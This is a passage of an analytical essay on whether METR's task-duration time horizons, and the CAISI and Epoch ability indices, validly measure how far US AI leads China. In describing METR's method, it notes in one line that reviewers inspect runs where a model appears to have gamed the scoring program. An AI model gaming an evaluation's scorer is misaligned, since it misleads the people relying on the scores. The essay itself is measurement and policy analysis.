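# Is autonomous task duration a valid measure of national AI advantage?

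## How task-duration scores are made and turned into a gap between countries

The task-completion time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a professional two hours. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has published scores for leading models since.

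The measure caught on because hours of work are easy to picture and because the scores rose along a steady exponential curve. People then began using it to argue about how far the United States leads China in AI. They usually want the lead in months, and they can derive such a figure from any test score with a date attached. Whether that figure means much depends on how the score is produced and how many further steps lie between one model's score and a claim about a country.

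### The tasks and the people timed on them

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the first version of the test from 170 tasks in three sets. The largest set, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take a person eight hours. The third set, SWAA, has 66 one-step tasks that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote these so that early models such as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer, could complete some of the tasks.

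The tasks vary widely in length. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the test-taker works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip. A program checks every result, so the suite excludes work whose quality only a person can judge.

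Most published analysis is based on version 1.1 of the suite, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and corrected 53 others, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

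The human times for HCAST come from professionals in the three technical fields, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating each other's times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count about four attempts at a typical task. For the one-step items, METR timed its own staff on a purpose-built web page, because the ordinary set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is longer than a two-second task. RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours for everybody. METR enters that as the length of the task, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

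Where several people succeed at an HCAST task, METR combines their times using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. If two people take one hour each and a third takes eight, the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes, while the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8). One slow worker therefore raises the geometric mean less. Kwa and colleagues chose it because completion times bunch together on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted the models' results better than the ordinary average did.

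This calculation leaves out failed attempts. In the first version, only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR excluded the failures because they often showed little about how hard a task was. Its pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task that suited them better. But if only quick or lucky people finish a hard task, its recorded time is too short, and a model that completes it gets too little credit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that horizons were 28 to 47% longer when it accounted for the failures.

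METR has no usable human time for 29% of its 228 tasks, because nobody attempted the task under proper conditions or too few people succeeded. For these it uses an expert's estimate or a time from an informal trial run. They tend to be the longer tasks, and METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This affects comparisons between countries because the long tasks separate the strongest models from those just behind. A weaker model's horizon may fall in a range where METR has measured times, while the leader's falls where it mostly lacks them.

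A measured hour is closer to an hour of a capable newcomer's work than to an hour worked by somebody who knows the job. METR's contractors are new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

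### From test runs to a number of hours

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. Staff try out the combination on a small, separate set of tasks and fix obvious faults. They then run it six independent times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may produce. People review any run in which the model seems to have gamed the scoring program. Each run counts as either a success or a failure.

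METR then fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Each model tested has its own values of a and b, where a rises with the model's general strength and b sets how quickly its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that best fit the runs, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that no one family dominates.

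Solving this equation for t gives the horizon. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. At an 80% chance, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b) minutes.

A hypothetical model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 2⁴, or 16 minutes. With this value of b, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success.

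| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The fourfold drop between the two horizons is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so anyone who needs reliable work should expect a model to handle much shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests.

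"Autonomous task duration" is measured by how long a task would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it posts new scores, says explicitly that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for eight hours. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, and METR does not report how long the model took. A model would not score higher for spending a day on a ten-minute problem. METR would also treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

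A 50% success rate at a given task length reflects a mix of tasks the model always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it completes only some of the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't make a model equal to a person with eight hours to work. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to their own contractors, they got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay the contractors for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low, again because of the incentive to give up.

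The scores form a well-known upward trend when plotted against models' release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. In the March 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but warned against taking the number literally. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reported that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a human about a work week. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days for models since 2023, as measured with version 1.1 of the suite. The doubling time matters a great deal for the gap between countries.

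### Three ideas from the theory of testing

Psychologists and educational researchers have long worried about what test scores mean, and three of their ideas run through the dispute over AI scores.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. A typing test can give consistent results and still be a poor measure of how well somebody writes. Nguyen and Fithian divide the construct validity of time horizons into five questions. Their analysis of software ability assumes that the tasks represent the real work of interest, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough to describe how a model performs on a task, and that human time means the same thing across tasks and has been measured well by METR. It tests whether human time predicts which tasks models fail, and whether equal steps in the score represent equal steps in ability across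 the whole scale. National advantage is a much broader construct. A horizon is a good measure of it only if the score measures software ability well and software ability is itself a good measure of a country's position.

Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from nothing but a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

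log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A test-taker with ability 3 has a 50% chance of answering a question of difficulty 3 correctly. The chance is 73% for a question of difficulty 2 and 27% for one of difficulty 4. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. The scale therefore has no natural unit, and an ability of 3 is hard to explain to an outsider.

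METR's curve has the same shape, but IRT bases a question's difficulty on how test-takers perform, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, and fixes it before any model has tried the task. The result is therefore in hours, and METR can compute each model's horizon separately. In IRT, a new set of test-takers can shift everybody's score by changing the difficulty estimates. Unlike IRT, METR's method assumes that tasks that are slow for people are hard for models. This held fairly well on average across the first suite, where human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates, but individual tasks can depart from it badly. One repair job in METR's software needed only simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer under five minutes, yet no model completed it properly in about 30 runs.

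The third idea is differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability. Suppose a maths exam includes a question about batting averages in cricket. Among pupils who do equally well on the rest of the exam, 80% of those who follow cricket get it right, compared with 60% of those who don't. The question is partly testing knowledge of cricket. One such question has little effect on total scores, but an exam with 30 of them would show a gap in maths between cricketing and non-cricketing countries, and much of that gap would be due to knowledge of cricket.

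The same could happen with AI models. Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally good programmers overall, but a set of tasks relies on a software library that was common in the American model's training data and rare in the Chinese model's. The American model will do better on those tasks. That difference belongs in the score if the test is meant to measure skill with that library. If that skill is incidental, the difference is a bias in favor of the American model. METR's equation has no term for where a model comes from, so it wouldn't correct the horizon for this kind of bias in the choice of tasks. To detect it, an analyst would have to compare American and Chinese models of equal overall ability task by task.

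### From a model's score to a country's lag

To compare countries, an analyst assigns each model to the country where its developer is based and tracks the best model each country has released so far. That model's score is the country's frontier, which rises whenever a new release beats it. The analyst then finds when the leader's frontier reached the level of the follower's best model and counts the months from that date to the release of the follower's model.

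The first step can go wrong because METR may not have tested a country's best model. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and the list includes few Chinese ones. The last Chinese model in its log of additions up to May 2026 is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. Any gap read off the chart after that compared a current American model with an older Chinese one. Release dates also show only roughly when a country had an ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had access to a version from February 24.

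"The gap" can mean two different lags. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which is largely a matter of record. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

If time horizons follow smooth trends, both lags can be calculated from the ratio between the two countries' horizons. If R is the leader's horizon divided by the follower's, the number of doublings between them is log₂(R). The backward-looking lag is that number times the leader's past doubling time, and the forward-looking lag is that number times the follower's future doubling time. Suppose the leader's best model has a horizon of 12 hours and the follower's has a horizon of three, a ratio of 4, or two doublings. If the leader has been doubling every four months, it passed the three-hour mark eight months ago. If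 the follower doubles every six months, it will need a year to reach 12 hours. The two lags are equal only if the follower's future doubling time matches the leader's past one, and their length still depends on what that doubling time is. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the same two doublings make a lag of 14 months.

Chinese and American models rarely have exactly the same score, so the analyst also has to choose how to estimate the lag between them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous essay from July 2026, describes three ways to do this. The analyst can measure from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, which makes the lag look short, or from the one scoring just below, which makes it look long. The third way is to fit a smooth line through each country's frontier and measure the distance between the lines.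 This makes the estimate steadier but can hide a sudden break in the trend, which may be what the argument is about.

The essay's worked example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. For this example, the essay uses two broader scores instead of time horizons. One is the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines tests using weights chosen by hand. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests through IRT. For that index, scaling01 had to compute a preliminary value for Kimi K3 from the results available in the model's first days.

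| Score | Lag measured from neighbouring American models | Lag between fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

So in one week, one Chinese model was anywhere from five weeks to six months behind, and all of these lags are backward-looking. To estimate a forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line on the Epoch index until it met Mythos Preview's estimated score. The projected date was March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The essay reports this as a gap of 11 months, counted from Mythos Preview's release in April. Counted from July, when scaling01 was writing, the gap was under eight months. Neither count is wrong, but a reader who saw "11 months behind" in a headline could not tell which one it was, or that it was a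 forecast.

### What "advantage" might mean

A lag in months does not show what the follower lacks. People use "national advantage in AI" to mean at least three different things, and whether task duration is a valid measure depends on which one they mean.

Some people use "national AI advantage" to mean that a country has the best model. This sense is closest to what METR does, since a time horizon ranks models by broad ability at technical work. The main doubts are about the measurement itself, such as whether the hours are accurate and whether METR tests every country's models equally well.

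Others mean that the country leads in the few abilities that could change the balance of power, above all breaking into computer systems and speeding up AI research. A general score can overstate or understate these abilities, because models are better at some tasks than others. Kimi K3 matched the best American model on a test of writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill directly useful in AI research. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older. Moonshot published results on 35 tests at the launch, and scaling01 noticed that none of them covered cyberattack or biology. METR's suite includes cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, so it is somewhat relevant to this second sense. But it combines the results from all its tasks into one number, so two models with the same horizon could be good at quite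 different tasks.

The third meaning is the ability to run many copies of a good model, quickly and cheaply, in laboratories, companies and armed forces. This depends on chips, electricity and money at least as much as on the model. scaling01 points out that in an all-out race or a war between the two countries, it would matter whether one had a million of the latest chips or only older and slower ones, because chips limit how many copies can run and how fast. Time horizons exclude this by design. METR counts a run as a success whether the model took a minute or several hours, within the limits, and the score would be the same for a country that could run ten copies of the model and one that could run ten million.

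## The case for task duration as a sign of who leads

The argument for using task duration, even though it doesn't account for chips, is that the best model may soon matter more than anything else because it will help build its successors. Few people apply the whole argument to countries. scaling01 comes closest, reasoning that if horizons keep doubling every four months for two or three more years, models will do work that takes people months or years. The arithmetic is correct, since starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, two years of such growth gives about 19 working weeks and three years gives about three working years. scaling01 writes that even if the trend held only for coding, superhuman coders would be "obviously a gigantic strategic advantage for whoever controls them".

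Others supply the parts about AI research and hacking. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. The abilities that matter most between countries are automating AI research and breaking into computer systems, and both take long stretches of work without human help.
2. The length of the tasks a model can complete tracks its capacity for such work.
3. A lead in this capacity compounds, because better models speed up the making of the next ones.
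4. So the country whose models have the longer time horizon holds the advantage.

### Why long tasks would matter so much

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers by the blogger foxphilip, makes the link to AI research most clearly. Foxphilip writes that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should arguably follow METR's chart, and answers the complaint that it covers little besides software by saying that software is the part to watch. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a company whose AI could code better than the best people could use it to speed up its own research.

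The best statement of this argument as it applies to hacking is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anybody else had one. In this case, being first by even a few months gives a country an advantage.

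Task length plausibly tracks this kind of ability. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Chaining vulnerabilities is similar, since each step depends on the last.

But research also takes judgment about what is worth doing. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Most of the tests below apply to this second premise: whether software tasks represent strategic ability, whether the hours can be treated as quantities, whether Chinese models are tested on equal terms, and whether models were exposed to the tasks before testing.

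### Why a lead might compound

Exponential growth alone doesn't make a lead compound. If two countries' horizons both double every four months and one country is eight months behind, it stays eight months behind, with a horizon a quarter as long as the leader's. The lead grows only if the leader's models shorten the leader's doubling time by more than the follower's models shorten the follower's.

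METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, offers some evidence that better models speed up research. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so a lag of a few months could mean noticeably slower research, at least on a task like this one.

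According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

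If the finding is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than two times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

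Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in the form

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making two to three times as many discoveries takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation relies on simple assumptions and the staff figure is self-reported.

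The same formula also limits the argument about countries, because a country with equal labor but a quarter of the experiment compute makes discoveries at half the rate, however good its models are. Anthropic's account of compounding starts with compute. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and the cycle speeds up as models take over the research. A long horizon would then be partly a result of the advantage in chips, and a country could lose the lead while its models still scored well.

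A follower may also share in the speed-up. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models as tools for their own research. The growth rates in scaling01's July essay fit a compounding lead for Anthropic better than one for the United States. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while the Chinese company Z.ai was gaining 16 and OpenAI and Moonshot 14 each. Each company's trend line rests on only a few models, however.

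### How policy writers put the comparison

Policy writers usually state the gap between American and Chinese AI in months and don't mention time horizons. Anthropic's paper ranks the intelligence of models as the most important of four fronts in the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It puts American systems "at least several months ahead" and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but never cites a time horizon. Defence Matters reports that Chris McGuire warned that Chinese models are only about seven months behind, and linked his warning to the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview.

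A speaker in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a discussion published by Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), used a figure of six to nine months for the gap between leader and follower. The speaker added that even a steady gap becomes worrying once the follower's models pass certain thresholds of ability. This complicates the case for task duration, because models past those thresholds are dangerous even if the leader's models remain ahead.

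Some writers come closer to making this argument. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. It also calls for extending the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as matching the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8, and treated this as a sign of how fast China might close the gap. The article uses autonomous work as evidence of national position, but gives no task duration in hours.

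Since even scaling01 measures the gap with other scores, time horizons mostly serve to explain why a lead would matter.

### The practical merits

The measure's main attraction is its unit, because a minister or a general can understand "two hours of a professional's work" but not "154 on the Epoch index". Critics acknowledge this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the chart one of the clearest ways anybody had found to communicate AI's growth.

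A horizon also has no built-in maximum. A test scored in percent stops being useful when models approach 100, whereas METR can keep adding longer tasks. In practice it has struggled to add them fast enough. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. Cotra noted in March that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Uncertainty about the leader alone therefore spanned more than three and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. The November update has longer tasks, which should help.

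Beyond one year, a longer horizon might also not mean a stronger model. foxphilip suggests that people can break even very complex problems into pieces that take a year or less, in which case a model with a one-year horizon might be able to do anything in its field.

METR also keeps its tasks largely private, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them, deliberately or by accident, than on tests anyone can download. When it tests an open-weight model, it looks for a hosting company that will store none of the data, so that the tasks don't leak.

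### Agreement with Epoch's index

If time horizons reflect something real, other measures of ability should move with them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, checked whether its own index of AI ability and METR's time horizons sped up at the same time. It took the best score on its index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, which gave 17 record-setting models, and fitted a line with one bend. The line fit best with the bend at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. On METR's series, Epoch found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

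Both results show progress speeding up during 2024, but they match only loosely on when and by how much. Epoch's 90% interval for the acceleration on its own index is 1.3 to 3.1 times, which includes METR's 1.4. Its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes METR's date of October 2024. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent one, in September 2024, five months after the bend in Epoch's series and a month before the bend in METR's. Epoch also didn't test its bent line against a smooth accelerating curve, so there may have been no sudden change.

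A shared acceleration is better evidence that the two measures are related than a shared rise, because nearly every measure of AI has gone up since 2021. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but that doesn't mean that taller seven-year-olds know more words. In the same way, to compare countries we need to know whether the two measures agree about models released around the same time. We can't learn this from the comparison of trends, because no Chinese model ever held the top score in either series. The scores that Epoch published with its analysis give some idea.

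| Model | Country | Released | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | United States | April 2025 | 144.9 | 77 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States and Britain | June 2025 | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | United States | August 2025 | 143.8 | 114 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 145.1 | 54 minutes |

These four models have nearly the same index score, but the longest horizon is about three times the shortest. The two measures rank the models in exactly opposite orders, from Gemini, with the highest index score and the shortest horizon, to Claude Opus 4.1, with the lowest score and the longest horizon. Some of this is noise, since the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 25 to 98 minutes. Nationality alone doesn't explain the differences, because Gemini's horizon is shorter than Kimi's.

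The index and time horizon agree about the trend but still give different national gaps. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, it was just under seven months behind the American frontier on the index, and between eight and eleven months behind by time horizon, depending on which neighbouring American model we count from. Similarly, ErnestScribbler found that in METR's own data the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every change of method, but individual horizons moved much more.

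Two tests can also agree while both fail to measure the same thing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Naam similarly criticizes forecasters who convert Epoch scores into time horizons. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's.

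### What METR says the number does not mean

METR cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do all the intellectual work a person could do in two hours. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. One country's models could therefore have a longer horizon than another's in software but a shorter one in, say, operating drones.

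An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. The tasks cover a narrow range of fields, and the hours are how long a newcomer would take. METR adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

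METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the best models, and American models are missing too. As of its May update, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It has put models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot on the same chart as American ones, but draws no conclusion there about which country leads.

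Task duration suits METR's own purpose better than it suits comparing countries. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the capability trend to put an upper limit on the risks from models that developers might build over the following six months. An estimate that is double the true value does little harm there, because it makes the limit more cautious. In a comparison between an American and a Chinese model, the same error in one score would add or remove one doubling, or about four months of lead.

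## The case for one ability score drawn from many tests

METR's time horizons come from a single set of technical tasks, and METR has tested few Chinese models on them. Another approach uses item response theory to combine results from many tests into one ability score, then compares countries on that score. People who favor this approach think the score reflects general ability better than any single test can.

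The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI tester, came to this method gradually. When CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it published a table of scores on eight benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 was far ahead on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 73.5% to Kimi's 40%. Kimi was slightly ahead on a high-school maths competition, by 93.1% to 91.8%. The table showed where each model was stronger, but readers couldn't use it to work out how many months one was behind the other.

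### How CAISI gets from answers to months

By May 2026, CAISI had a way to combine results from many tests into one ability score. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To estimate ability, it used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

CAISI then fitted the Rasch model, the one-parameter version of IRT described earlier. CAISI says it chose this model because the model is simple and predicts results well.

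The fit gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Mathematics has three of the nine benchmarks and abstract reasoning has one, so without this rule mathematics would count for more. If two models are scored on the same benchmarks, the one with the higher weighted average also gets the higher ability score. IRT mainly helps when models have been scored on different benchmarks, and it puts the differences between models on a scale with a definite meaning.

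Finally, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI fits a straight line to the scores of each country's frontier models over time, starting with the arrival of reasoning models in OpenAI's o1. A reader can then measure the lag between the two lines, or count the time since the release of the American model that a Chinese one matches.

V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by about eight months. In July, using 15 benchmarks and again 35 models, it rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, so this lag was about six months.

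### What a gap of 460 points means

The best American model in the May evaluation, GPT-5.5, scored 1260, which is 460 points above V4 Pro. CAISI's scale works like chess ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10. For any other gap,

odds multiplier = 10^(gap / 400)

and 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 Pro completes 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true multiplier is probably between 11 and 18.

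The gaps on single benchmarks look much smaller.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4 Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
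| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

On the two remaining maths tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and 100%, so the ratio depends on one or two problems.

Much of the difference comes from averaging. The multiplier of 14 applies to the odds of completing each task, while a benchmark score is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro completes 95% of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 1% of those in the hard half, for an overall score of 48%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would complete 99.6% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, for an overall score of 56%. The odds implied by the two overall scores differ by a factor of only 1.4, because GPT-5.5 can barely improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the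 hard ones.

Faulty questions can also shrink the ratio. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 90%, and strong models' scores bunch together below that ceiling. PortBench's ratio is also rough because the benchmark gives partial credit for each hidden check a program passes, so its 78% is not a share of tasks completed.

Averaging could explain why every ratio is below 14, and benchmarks with a wider spread of difficulty would have lower ratios. But V4 Pro could also be closer to GPT-5.5 at some kinds of work than at others, or its developers could have trained it on material similar to the public tests. We can't distinguish between these explanations using only the published averages.

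### How Epoch's index differs

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, allows benchmarks to differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has a difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%, and a slope, which determines how sharply the expected score rises with ability. Epoch compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the abstract puzzles in CAISI's suite. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

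The same gap in ability can look large on one benchmark and small on another. A difference of eight ECI points multiplies the odds by 1.9 on WeirdML and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI. CAISI's model has no slopes, so it can account for such a contrast only through the mix of easy and hard tasks in each benchmark.

Epoch uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, whereas CAISI uses results on individual questions. Epoch doesn't weight benchmarks by domain. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model doesn't need a score on every one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Benchmarks that several models share link the rest of the scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

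On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many of the strongest are Chinese.)

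Those last two numbers don't quite fit together. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The lag could be shorter than that because the frontier has sped up recently, or because it rises in jumps, so a follower can match a fairly recent model and still be well below the newest one.

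Time horizons give a similar average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, that lag means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. The similar average gives some support to using task duration as a rough guide, although the estimate compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States.

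### Kimi K3 and its successor

Results for single models vary much more than the averages. The British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. The estimates of Kimi K3's overall lag come from independent analysts.

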